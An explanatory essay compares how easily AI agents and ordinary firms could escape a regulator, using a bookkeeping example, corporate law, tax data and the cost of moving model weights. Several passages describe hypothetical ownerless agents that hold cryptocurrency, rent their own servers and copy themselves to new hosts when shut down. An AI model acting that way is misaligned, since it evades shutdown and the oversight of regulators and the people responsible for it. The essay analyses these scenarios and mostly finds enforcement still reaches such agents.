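# Would AI agents be more mobile across jurisdictions than firms?

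## The claim that agents could leave any jurisdiction

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools, accounts or money, with little human direction. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, uses the word similarly, for systems that act autonomously in pursuit of goals. Because an agent is software, some writers expect it to cross borders far more easily than a company with offices and staff. A few of them conclude that no single government could hold agents to its rules, because an agent could always leave. Similar arguments were made earlier about tax havens, ship registers and the competition between states to sell company charters.

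Suppose a country passes a law requiring a licensed human accountant to sign every entry that software makes in a client's accounts. This roughly doubles the cost of automated bookkeeping for a small company. Three businesses in the capital sell that service, and each now has a reason to consider moving abroad.

An ordinary firm, meaning a company whose work is done mainly by human staff, might have forty bookkeepers, an office lease, a bank account and a few hundred local clients, and use software for routine entries. To leave, its owners would have to move or replace forty people. An agent-run firm in the same business also has legal owners, in this example two shareholders who live in the capital, but AI agents do nearly all of its work on rented servers. An ownerless agent does the same bookkeeping, but no identifiable person or company answers for it. It takes its fees in cryptocurrency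 and pays its server bills from the same wallet, and whoever launched it has lost interest, died or never left a name. This last case is still partly hypothetical. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in detail in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, but wrote in April 2026 that none yet existed in full.

The agent-run firm would mostly send files abroad. Some of them contain the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to input. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, but developers of closed models keep them and sell access, so a bookkeeping firm that uses a closed model has no weights to move. The rest is the agent's running state, which consists of its memory of each client, its instructions and files, its connections to tools such as tax software, and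 the access keys to its accounts and money. Without the running state, the model would still be capable but would have no record of the clients. The weights and running state can't be used without compute, which means the chips that train and run models and the data centers and power that support those chips.

The three businesses face an enforcer, a body that sets rules and can penalize those who break them. An enforcer is usually a state or a group of states acting together. Here it is the country's accounting regulator, backed by courts and police. The regulator's reach consists of the people, assets, hardware, customers or supplies through which it can penalize rule-breakers. It includes the forty bookkeepers, the two shareholders, any server in a local data center and every client with a local address.

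### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes the standard definitions from an influential American summary of the field. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for some person, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of the state's courts or tribunals to apply that law, and jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance.

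A state can make rules for much that happens outside its borders, but its power to enforce them there is much more limited. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, gives territory and nationality as the two fundamental grounds for jurisdiction, which cover everything in a state's territory and its nationals, including companies, wherever they are. Under the effects doctrine, states also claim power over conduct abroad that causes harm at home, though using it against purely economic harm has caused considerable friction. A state may not send its officers to arrest a person or seize property in another state without that state's consent. So the bookkeeping country could plausibly declare that its law binds anyone, anywhere, who keeps the books of its resident companies, but it could not lawfully switch off a server in another country on its own.

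The American company Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, shows how wide this gap can get. According to the privacy organisation noyb, the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch data protection authorities fined Clearview roughly 100 million euros in total. The company did not challenge the decisions, and the authorities found no way to enforce them. The EU's data protection regulation already allowed these fines, since it covers any company that processes EU residents' data. But European regulators cannot directly seize assets or compel payment in the United States, as Solomon (2025) reported, and many countries do not treat a foreign administrative penalty as binding. The regulators also had no obvious target within the EU, where Clearview has no establishment, according to noyb in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

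Clearview may not have escaped entirely. noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria to test whether criminal law can work where fines have not. Criminal law can apply to individuals, who may travel to places where it can be enforced. Clearview did contest its £7.5 million fine in Britain. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) gives 19 to 21 October 2026 as the dates of the latest hearing, on how far UK law extends to firms outside the UK. The company argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). This suggests the company did not think it could ignore the order without consequences.

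### Relocating and acting from a distance

Clearview acted on Europeans from the United States; it did not flee Europe. Relocating means moving people, hardware, assets or a company from one territory to another, whereas acting across a border means serving or affecting people in one country while staying in another. Oxman gives the example of a fraud in which someone in one country uses the mail or electronic communications to persuade residents of a second country to send their money to a third.

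States have long regulated conduct of this kind. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to act against sales of Nazi items on its auction site, even though the site ran on servers in the United States and mainly served users there. According to Oxman, American courts generally look for activity targeted at the place where the court sits. A bookkeeping service with a few hundred clients in one capital would probably meet even that narrower test.

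The agent-run firm's easiest option is to move its agents to servers abroad and keep serving the same clients, who might notice nothing. The regulator would lose jurisdiction over the hardware but keep it over the clients, who bank locally and file local tax returns, and over the two shareholders, whom it could still regulate as nationals even if they also moved abroad. An ownerless agent that controls no company has no nationality, because it is neither a person nor a legal entity. A state that wanted to make rules for it would have to rely on territory, the effects doctrine, or the nationality of someone else, such as the client.

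### What can move

"Leaving" therefore covers several different moves. LoPucki (2018) distinguishes three of them in *Algorithmic Entities*, an article on companies and other legal entities that have no human controllers.

Algorithms move most easily. LoPucki writes that they can cross a border as easily as someone can download a program from a foreign server, and that copies can exist in many countries at once. An intelligent program could back itself up in several places and use encryption to avoid detection. LoPucki allows that governments might still win a contest with such a program, but sets the question aside as technical and assumes for the rest of the article that they will not.

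Assets and operations can move too, but a government can seize whatever stays behind. LoPucki describes two ways governments use this power. They can write rules that apply abroad and take legal action against the local assets of anyone who breaks them, as the United States has done to give its bankruptcy courts power over debtors' foreign property. They can also make obeying their rules a condition of doing business in the country.

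A company's place of incorporation is the jurisdiction whose law creates it and governs its internal affairs. Most of the jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey let a company change its place of incorporation without moving anything physical. The old jurisdiction then loses its authority over the entity but can still regulate any operations that remain there. If the agent-run firm re-registered abroad and left its servers and clients where they were, it would come under a different company law, but the bookkeeping law would still apply.

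A business can also spread these parts over several countries. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) imagines a firm that wants to sell AI-generated election misinformation, which its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from an Irish firm, using training data from a country with weak privacy law. It leases a data center in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey, so no single state can reach the whole operation.

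LoPucki's division leaves out identity and customers, a fourth thing that may or may not move. A bookkeeper's business depends on clients who know whom they are dealing with, and often on a licence or a record of past work. A company's clients, licence and record attach to its name on a register. It is less clear what they would attach to in an agent, since, as *How to Count AIs* points out, AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. That article calls for both "thin" identification, which ties each action of an AI to a human principal, and "thick" identification, which tells one agent from another. Thin identification is impossible for an ownerless agent, which by definition has no human principal. If the agent has also made ten copies of itself in four countries, a client may struggle to tell which of them did last year's accounts.

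| What might move | Ordinary firm | Agent-run firm | Ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Accounting software, a small part of the business | Running state, and the weights if the firm holds them | Running state and weights, which are most of what there is |
| Assets and operations | Staff, office, bank account | Rented servers, bank account | Rented servers, cryptocurrency wallet |
| Legal entity | A company with human owners | A company with human owners | None, or a company with no human behind it |
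| Identity and customers | Firm's name, licences, local clients | Firm's name, licences, local clients | Online accounts and wallet address, local clients |

### The argument in five premises

Put in full, the argument that agents could escape any one enforcer runs as follows.

1. An agent's weights and running state can be copied abroad cheaply.
2. Suitable hardware is available there.
3. The agent can own property and make contracts there, or needs no owner.
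4. It keeps its identity and its customers.
5. Once gone, it is beyond the reach of the enforcer it left.

Any single enforcer's rules therefore become optional, in the sense that an agent can escape them more easily than it can obey them.

The bookkeeping case shows that the conclusion needs every one of these. If the weights belong to a developer who respects the new law, the agent cannot take them along and has to find another model or stay. If it can take them but finds no hardware, the weights are stored abroad but cannot run. Even if it has both, somebody still has to rent the server, sign up the client and receive the fee. An agent that can neither do these things itself nor find a company or person to do them cannot operate a business.

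The clearest cost of moving is lost business. An agent might set up abroad easily but lose every client, because they want a bookkeeper with a local licence or because its ratings stayed on a local platform. Paying an accountant to sign would then have been cheaper than moving to escape the signature rule. Even an agent that moved its weights and running state and kept its clients could remain within the regulator's reach, because the regulator could forbid the clients to use it, fine the shareholders, or put pressure on the company that supplies its chips.

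The premise that a departing agent can keep its customers conflicts with the premise that the regulator can no longer reach it. If a bookkeeping agent keeps several hundred clients in the capital, the regulator can still penalize it through them. Giving them up would make the agent safer but reduce its income. The argument is strongest for an agent whose customers never lived in the country that made the rule, but such an agent is escaping only one kind of rule, a rule about where the work happens.

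For agents to be able to leave any jurisdiction, they must have somewhere else to go, wherever they start, that offers hardware and a tolerable legal position and does not cooperate with the enforcer they left. Some states have passed blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to help enforce certain foreign laws, and a state willing to do this would make a good refuge. Other states may act together. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects the risk of companies shopping for lenient rules to push governments towards common standards within clubs of like-minded countries, but also expects the countries' differing interests to get in the way. A club that acts together counts as one enforcer, so the larger it is, the fewer places an agent can go to escape it.

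Much of this is already true of firms. An ordinary firm can own property and sign contracts in a foreign country, and can put assets out of a regulator's reach. An agent-run firm would also have a workforce that someone can copy over a network, and if an agent had no owner, there would be no one to fine or arrest.

### Who argues for it

Nussbaum made an early version of the case in 2023, about firms that use AI rather than about agents. Ships are huge and easy to track, yet owners can register them under whichever flag suits them, so Nussbaum argues that AI systems should be even harder to hold in place. LoPucki's older version goes further. Because an entity can change its governing law quickly and governments compete to sell charters, LoPucki finds it "virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control of entities." That claim is about who, or what, may run a company,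 so it bears directly on the premise about owning and contracting. It is much less relevant to a rule about bookkeeping, which LoPucki agrees a government can enforce against whatever remains in its territory.

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that headquarters, management teams, shareholders and the need to do business in major markets all tie ordinary companies to places. Firms made up entirely of AIs, if they come about, would have "much higher jurisdictional choice," because more of their labour could move between data centers. The essay predicts that such firms would choose a location by its supply of compute, its electricity prices and its approach to regulation. This prediction is about countries competing for agents, and it could hold even if every country enforced its rules on the agents that came.

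Qu and colleagues come closest to the full argument. They describe agents that earn their own money, rent their own servers and copy themselves to new hosts when someone shuts an old one down. They write that regulation based on location or legal entity "may be less effective" for these agents. To the objection that governments and cloud providers could stop such agents, they reply that central control "affects prevalence, not existence." If they are right, some agents would escape any given enforcer. The five-premise argument also requires that escaping be cheaper than complying for an agent with an ordinary business to run.

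## How mobile firms already are

Firms have long moved away from rules they dislike, but some parts of a firm move far more easily than others. A company can change the country whose law governs it without moving its offices or staff, and it can report its profits in a country where it employs almost nobody. Moving the offices, machines and people that do the work is slower and costs more. Whether agents would be more mobile than firms therefore depends on which part of a firm we compare them with.

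### The legal shell

LoPucki describes four ways for a company to change its place of incorporation.

A company can move through an asset sale, in which it sets up a second company in the destination, transfers everything it owns to it, and dissolves. This works between almost any two jurisdictions and may leave no public record of the move, but it can trigger taxes, and some assets are slow or expensive to transfer. The company can instead merge into the second company if the law of both places allows it.

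A conversion is simpler because the company stays the same entity and only changes its governing law. Delaware lets a foreign corporation convert by filing an election, without winding up its affairs. Delaware and Nevada also offer domestication, which lets a company from outside the United States exist under two laws at once. It can later drop either one, so a company that distrusts its home government can prepare its exit years ahead.

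LoPucki surveyed the law on such moves in eight jurisdictions outside the United States as it stood in 2017 and 2018. Six (the Cayman Islands, the Ras Al Khaimah free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Germany, India and Switzerland) let companies both enter and leave by at least one method. Japan and China allowed neither, which LoPucki explains by saying that they seem to use company law to control foreign investment rather than to raise revenue or attract capital. A business could still leave either country by selling its assets and sending the money abroad, but it would no longer be a working company.

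Some European countries have resisted this kind of shopping with the real-seat doctrine, which requires a business to incorporate in the country where it has its administrative center. A country that applies the doctrine treats a business incorporated elsewhere as if it had never incorporated. The EU's highest court weakened the doctrine in 1999, in a case about a company called Centros that was registered in Britain but did no business there. Centros wanted to run its entire business through a branch in Denmark, which would let it avoid Denmark's higher share capital requirement. Denmark refused to register the branch, and the court ruled that the refusal broke EU law.

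LoPucki concludes that an EU business can now incorporate in any EU country and be subject only to that country's company law. A company from a country without a suitable treaty lacks this right, but it can acquire the right by first moving its shell to a country with such a treaty.

LoPucki's survey covers what the law permits, but Delaware gives some idea of what companies do. More than two million businesses have their legal home there, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *DEXIT*, a briefing by the law firm Husch Blackwell. That is roughly two businesses for every resident, so most can have little in the state beyond a registered office.

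In early 2024 a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and the company moved its incorporation to Texas that June. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, mostly for Texas or Nevada, and five that moved in. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, and the largest of those was Dell.

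At the end of June 2026, 3,579 companies of that size had their headquarters in the United States and traded on the two main exchanges. The 33 that left Delaware equal less than 1% of that number, though a somewhat larger share of the companies that were incorporated there. Most new companies still choose Delaware, which attracted 87% of large stock market debuts in the first half of 2026, up from 77% in 2025. By value, its share was only 7%, because SpaceX chose Texas.

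These companies moved little besides their charters. Tesla, for example, already had its headquarters in Texas when it moved its charter there. Delaware lost the companies' fees and its authority over disputes between their owners and directors. *DExit* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that TripAdvisor told its shareholders it was paying about $250,725 a year in Delaware and would pay a $500 licence fee in Nevada. All 33 companies stayed in the United States, so they still had to obey federal law, as well as the law of every state where they had staff or customers.

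Even moving the shell requires the owners' consent. Until 2022, a company needed every shareholder's approval to leave Delaware, according to Inference Magazine; it now needs only a simple majority. Owners sometimes refuse. When the aircraft maker Archer Aviation proposed a move to Texas in June 2026, the proposal won only 31% of the vote. In the same season, Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026) reported that 17 companies had sought to make that move and that investors had so far approved 11 of the proposals.

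A small number of departures can still put pressure on a government. Delaware's legislature responded to the first ones by passing SB 21, which gave controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits. The state's supreme court upheld the law in February 2026, but the law firm Foley & Lardner notes that companies have kept leaving. In this narrow area of law, Delaware's rules are nearly optional for a company whose shareholders agree to leave.

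### Taxable profit

A company can also move its profit without moving its legal home. Suppose the ordinary bookkeeping firm sets up a subsidiary in a low-tax country, sells it the rights to its accounting software, and then pays it a yearly royalty to use that software. The royalty is a cost to the firm and income to the subsidiary, so much of the profit now appears in the low-tax country, even though the same forty people serve the same clients. A group of companies can get a similar result by borrowing from its own subsidiary at high interest, or by trading with it at distorted prices.

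*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of how much profit moves this way, based on comparing firms' profits with the wages they pay. In most countries, foreign-owned firms report slightly less profit per dollar of wages than local firms do, but in tax havens they report many times more. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned firms reported about $8 of profit for every $1 of wages, while local firms reported about 50 cents. If foreign-owned firms would have matched local ones without any shifting, about $7.50 of every $8 came from other countries.

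Tørsløv and colleagues added up these gaps between foreign and local firms across all havens and estimated that multinationals shifted $616 billion in 2015, or 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries. The estimate's weak point is that it assumes foreign and local firms would otherwise look alike, when a foreign chip plant may need more capital per worker than a local shop. They found that differences in capital could explain at most a tenth of the gap. A separate calculation from records of cross-border royalties, fees and interest gave almost the same total.

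*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, extends the series. The share of profits shifted rose from 4% in 1975 to a peak shortly before 2018, when an American tax reform took effect, and was 34%, or $1,038 billion, in 2023. American multinationals account for the whole decline since 2018. The share of profits they shifted fell from more than 50% to 41%, while the share for firms from other countries rose from 27% to 31%. According to Gidron and colleagues, profit shifting survives partly because tax authorities struggle to enforce the rule that a group must charge its own subsidiaries what it would charge an unrelated firm, and because it is often unclear what an unrelated firm would pay for intangible property such as patents and algorithms.

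A newer policy, the global minimum tax, removes some of the reward for shifting profits. It lets a country collect a top-up from a multinational group with more than €750 million in yearly revenue if another country taxes the group's profits at less than 15%. The tax began to apply in 2024, and more than 60 countries and territories have adopted it. The OECD (2026), the club of mostly rich countries that coordinated the scheme, used a model to estimate that the tax will reduce profit shifting by between 22.6% and 44.6%, compared with what would happen if no country had adopted it. The OECD warns that the effects may take time.

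So far, evidence on how firms responded to the global minimum tax covers only its first year. *MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, a companion study, compares multinational groups just above the revenue threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. It found that the groups above the threshold paid higher effective rates, with no significant fall in their investment or employment. Thomas reported for Reuters that governments collected an extra €79 billion to €109 billion. In January 2026, however, more than 145 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of the tax, according to Retail Banker International, so the first-year results may make the tax look more effective than it will be in later years.

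Firms and governments are also adapting to tighter international tax rules. In *The effect of global anti-tax avoidance efforts on sub-national profit shifting*, Gaul and Schulz (2026) found that the firms most affected by these rules expanded their presence in low-tax places inside a single country. In *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) expect low-tax countries to keep competing, partly through incentives for real activity within their borders.

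The minimum tax works because it doesn't need the haven's help. A parent company's home country can collect the top-up itself, so the subsidiary in the haven stays in place but loses much of its purpose. This is a useful precedent for dealing with agents that hide in a permissive country, although it took years to negotiate and its largest member has already won an exemption. The comparison is also limited because shifting profit helps a firm escape only tax. The bookkeeping firm could report all its income in Ireland and would still need a licensed accountant to sign each entry.

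### Plants and staff

Companies are much slower to move real activity. *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity* (Giroud and Rauh, 2019) uses American census records from 1977 to 2011 to follow firms with at least 100 employees and sites in two or more states. Standard corporations pay a state's corporate tax, while the owners of partnerships and some other firms pay personal income tax on the profits instead. The study compares the two groups because, if a state raises its corporate tax and only the corporations shrink, the cause is probably the tax and not a local slump.

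When a state raised its corporate tax by one percentage point, corporations reduced their number of sites there by about 0.5%, and employment at a typical site fell by about 0.4%. About half of this activity moved to other states where the same firms already operated, and the rest either disappeared or went abroad. After large tax changes, about half of the effect came in the first year and the rest in the second. Over ten years the reduction in sites grew to about 1.2%, although that figure depends on stronger assumptions.

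These numbers are modest, considering how easy it is to move within the United States. A firm that shifts work from one state to another keeps its currency, its language, its federal regulators and usually its customers. Moving to another country would normally be harder, though Giroud and Rauh found that multinationals responded more strongly than purely domestic firms.

Their results also depend on how states calculate their share of a firm's taxable income when it operates in several states. Some states give equal weight to the firm's payroll, property and sales in the state, and others count only sales. A one-point tax rise reduced the number of sites by about 0.67% under equal weights and by about 0.21% where only sales counted. Moving a plant does little to lower a firm's tax when the tax is based on where its customers are, so the firm has less reason to move.

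Studies of environmental rules have mixed results. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, Hanna (2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that those subject to tougher clean air rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. These firms did not especially favour developing countries, where one might expect the weakest rules.

In Europe, most research concerns the EU's carbon market, which makes power plants and factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit. Dechezlepretre et al. (2021) compared emissions by region within 1,122 multinational companies, 261 of them subject to the scheme, between 2007 and 2014. They found no evidence that it had pushed emissions out of Europe, even in energy-intensive companies. *European climate policy has, to date, not caused a demonstrable relocation*, from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank,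 similarly found no widespread move of energy-intensive production abroad.

The exceptions are more interesting for the question of agents. Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, matched German multinationals under the carbon market with similar firms outside it. On average the scheme had almost no effect on investment outside the EU, although the estimate is imprecise. But a group of firms that could relocate easily increased such investment by 52%, with a margin of error of 47 points, even though the scheme cost them relatively little. These firms emitted little and were outside the energy-intensive sectors it targeted. Heavy industry mostly stayed put, and Koch told Clean Energy Wire that this was because its high capital costs make moving expensive.

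Functions that need few people or machines also seem to be more sensitive to tax. *MNE Business Functions and Corporate Taxation* (2025) reports that multinationals place fewer of some functions in countries with higher effective tax rates, especially holding functions, which consist largely of owning other companies. This is an association, so it does not establish that higher taxes cause the difference.

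All of these studies measured fairly small burdens, such as a point or two of tax or a low carbon price. Dechezlepretre et al. limit their conclusion to modest price differences. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage*, which examines the carbon market's stricter phase from 2013 to 2020, presents its findings as contrary to the earlier ones. A rule that doubles the cost of bookkeeping is a much larger shock, and an ordinary firm might well leave in response. The studies do support a ranking of firms from the least mobile, those with heavy plant, to the most mobile, those with little to relocate.

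### Which ties agents would loosen

A firm's operations stay where they are because of its staff, managers, plant, customers, investors and any property the local government could seize. Replacing staff with agents would affect some of these much more than others.

Inference Magazine compares AI's possible effect on cognitive labour to the shipping container's effect on manufacturing, because labour could "hop between datacentres". It is plausible that AI would make a firm's staff easier to move. Most of an ordinary firm's bookkeepers would refuse to emigrate, so its owners would have to recruit and train replacements. An agent-run firm would not need to persuade anyone to move, and its agents would already be trained.

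AI agents may add less mobility than they seem to, because firms rarely move their people. They close one office and hire at another. Giroud and Rauh found that corporations in labour-intensive industries responded more strongly to state taxes than others did, which is hard to explain if staff are the main thing keeping a firm in place. A bookkeeping firm could already hire bookkeepers in a cheaper country and send them the files. Agents would make that kind of move faster and cheaper, and open it to firms too small to run a foreign office.

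The claim is also limited to work that agents can do. Inference Magazine's essay gives the example of science, where it predicts that AI systems will design experiments and interpret the results while people still carry them out. Laboratories need specialised equipment and staff who know how to use it, so they are inconvenient to rebuild elsewhere. Software alone would not remove a firm's need for experienced technicians in the new country. The essay suggests that an AI could guide untrained workers through a headset instead, but the firm would still have to employ people somewhere.

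Managers would tie an agent-run firm to a country less strongly than they tie an ordinary firm, because agents could take over daily decisions such as pricing and scheduling. The two shareholders would still appoint whoever is formally in charge, and some countries require that to be a human. With fewer people running the business, a regulator would have fewer to question or prosecute. The real-seat doctrine would also be harder to apply, since it depends on a company having an administrative center, and it's unclear where that would be if agents on servers in three countries made most of the decisions.

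Replacing all of a steelworks' office staff with AI agents would barely reduce the cost of moving it, because the heavy plant would still have to be moved. A bookkeeping firm has no such plant, but its agents need data centers, which have their own physical locations.

A firm's customers don't move just because it does. A government can therefore tie a firm's tax to where its customers are, as the American states that tax only sales do, and moving the work then does little to reduce the tax. An agent-run firm that serves the same few hundred clients as an ordinary firm is in the same position.

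Investors can also tie a firm to a place. The agent-run firm's shareholders live in the capital whether bookkeepers or agents do the work, and a larger firm would still want access to a major stock exchange. Agents might weaken this tie by making a business so cheap to start that it needs no outside money.

An agent-run firm would have less property that a local court could seize. An ordinary bookkeeping firm has furniture, computers and perhaps a lease deposit. An agent-run one on rented servers might own nothing in the country except a bank balance and the money its clients owe it. Those could still be worth taking, but the firm could keep the balance low.

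An ownerless agent and an agent-run firm can copy their workforces abroad equally easily, so the ownerless agent has no advantage in labour. It has the same customers and the same need for hardware as the firm, and differs only in having no owners or managers.

So Inference Magazine's claim holds for one tie and partly holds for two more, while the ties to plant, customers and investors would stay roughly the same. Agents would reduce the one-off cost of moving, but would do little about the continuing cost of being away from customers and capital. The biggest change would probably be in businesses like bookkeeping, where people at desks do most of the work and there is little equipment to leave behind. Koch and Basse Mama's results suggest that such firms were already the most ready to move.

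A company can already change its legal home by filing papers, and multinationals already shift about a third of the profit they earn abroad to tax havens. AI agents can add very little to either kind of mobility. If agents are more mobile than firms, it has to be in their operations, and that depends on how easily someone can copy a working agent to another country with everything it needs to do its job.

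## Moving the weights and the working memory

The argument's first premise is that someone can easily copy an agent's weights and running state abroad, which we can check with arithmetic. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second would send it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, it would take about 2.2 hours.

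The largest open-weight models are bigger than this. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI calls its newest one a "3T-class" model, meaning it has roughly 3 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the model would take about 40 minutes to send over the faster connection and under seven hours over the slower one. Real connections are often slower than advertised, but even at 100 megabits per second the trillion-parameter model would arrive within a day.

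The ordinary firm can also email its records abroad in an afternoon, but moving its office and forty bookkeepers would take far longer. The companies that Giroud and Rauh followed needed about two years to adjust fully to a large tax change, even within one country.

The firm often doesn't have to send the weights. If they are public, the new server can download them from a website. If they are closed, they stay with the developer and the agent keeps using them from its new location. Either way, the firm only has to move its running state, which may be much smaller. A bookkeeping firm with 300 clients and half a gigabyte of scanned invoices for each would have 150 gigabytes of files, which it could send in 20 minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

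### Renting a model or holding a copy

When an agent uses a closed model, software on its server sends the developer's computers a request, such as a client's bank statement with an instruction to sort the payments, and they send back an answer. The agent-run firm could move its server from the capital to Singapore overnight, but the model would still run wherever the developer hosts it.

This arrangement gives the firm some independence from its own regulator, which may be unable to pressure a foreign developer. But the developer can close the firm's account, which would stop the firm's agents working in every country at once. An ordinary firm rarely depends on a single supplier for nearly all its labour. A government with power over the developer can also force it to cut off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced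 models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

An agent built on an open-weight model avoids this dependence. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in early November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the model as available for independent deployment, though a model this size needs far more computing power than an office computer has. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no lab can enforce a guardrail once people have downloaded the weights. The article is about misuse, but the loss of control also makes agents more mobile, because downloaded copies would still work if Moonshot closed down or changed its mind about the release.

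A developer may still publish its weights under a licence with conditions. A court could enforce those conditions more easily against an agent-run firm than against an ownerless agent.

A firm that loses access to a closed model can switch to an open one, so the developer's leverage over the firm is limited by how much better the closed model is.

### How far open models are behind

Researchers usually measure this difference by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open model does now. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six.

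The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

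The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. If open-weight developers do this more, public benchmarks understate the gap.

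An agent or owner that wants a model no developer can switch off has to accept one that is some months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That gap was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

How much a firm loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on its work. The newsletter Interconnects notes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model because the best closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible. But once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls sharply. If the best closed models could sort invoices reliably last year, an open-weight model can probably do it now, and the bookkeeping firm would lose little by switching. A firm that tests its clients' software for security flaws would lose more,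 because its clients want whoever finds the most flaws and its rivals would have models half a year ahead.

How far open models lag behind closed ones also changes over time. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also uses an Artificial Analysis index, the gap peaked at nearly ten months around December 2024 and later narrowed to between two and three and a half months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four in 2026.

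The gap could widen again if the leading Chinese labs stopped publishing their weights. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). An agent that already had an open-weight model could keep using it, but would fall further behind as closed models improved.

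### Moving the running state

An agent's memory is mostly text, such as notes on how each client likes its accounts laid out. It also includes whatever the model is reading for its current task. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which is only a few megabytes of text. While reading, a model builds a much larger set of intermediate results that only the same model can use. The firm can leave those behind, because the model can rebuild them on the new server by rereading the text.

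Instructions are just as easy to copy. If the firm changes models during the move, it may have to rewrite some instructions, because those that suit one model can work less well with another.

The clients' files are also easy to copy, but the law may not allow it. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, lets companies send personal data outside the EU only under certain conditions. The bookkeeping country could also require firms to keep resident companies' financial records on servers inside its borders. The agent-run firm could move the records abroad in 20 minutes despite such a rule, but the regulator could still penalize it through its shareholders and clients.

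Connections to tools depend on the companies that run the tools. The firm can copy the settings that link its agents to a tax program, but the program's maker may sell it only to customers in certain countries, or charge for each copy of the agent that uses it. A bank may block a login from an unfamiliar country until the account holder confirms it. The agent-run firm's shareholder can phone the bank, but an ownerless agent has nobody who can prove that the account is theirs. The firm can't copy its bookkeeping licence, which belongs to its registered identity.

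An access key is a short string of characters that shows a service which account a request comes from. Anyone can copy one instantly, but the service that issued it can cancel it just as quickly. No company issues the key to a bitcoin wallet, and none can cancel it, which helps explain why an ownerless agent would keep its money in cryptocurrency. However, the companies behind some dollar-linked coins can freeze them. And if the wallet key is copied along with the agent, every copy can spend the whole balance.

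An agent can therefore take what it knows almost anywhere, but it needs permission from others to act on much of it. If the tax authority cancelled its key, the bookkeeping agent could still work out a client's tax bill in Singapore but couldn't file the return. An ordinary firm that moved abroad would depend on the same banks and software companies, so agents have no advantage here.

### American controls on weights

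Governments can also restrict the export of model weights. The United States tried this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the rule required a licence to export or re-export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, or to transfer them within a foreign country.

The control on weights had large exemptions. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it did not cover open-weight models, or any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model's training had passed the rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Another exception let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries send closed weights to most of the world.

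Because the rule exempted weaker closed models, it would loosen as open models improved. If open models were three or four months behind, the rule would control only the closed models that had moved ahead of them in roughly that time. It would hardly have affected the agent-run bookkeeping firm, because the firm would have been exempt if it used an open-weight model and would have had no weights to export if it used a closed one. The rule mainly concerned developers who wanted to store their own weights abroad.

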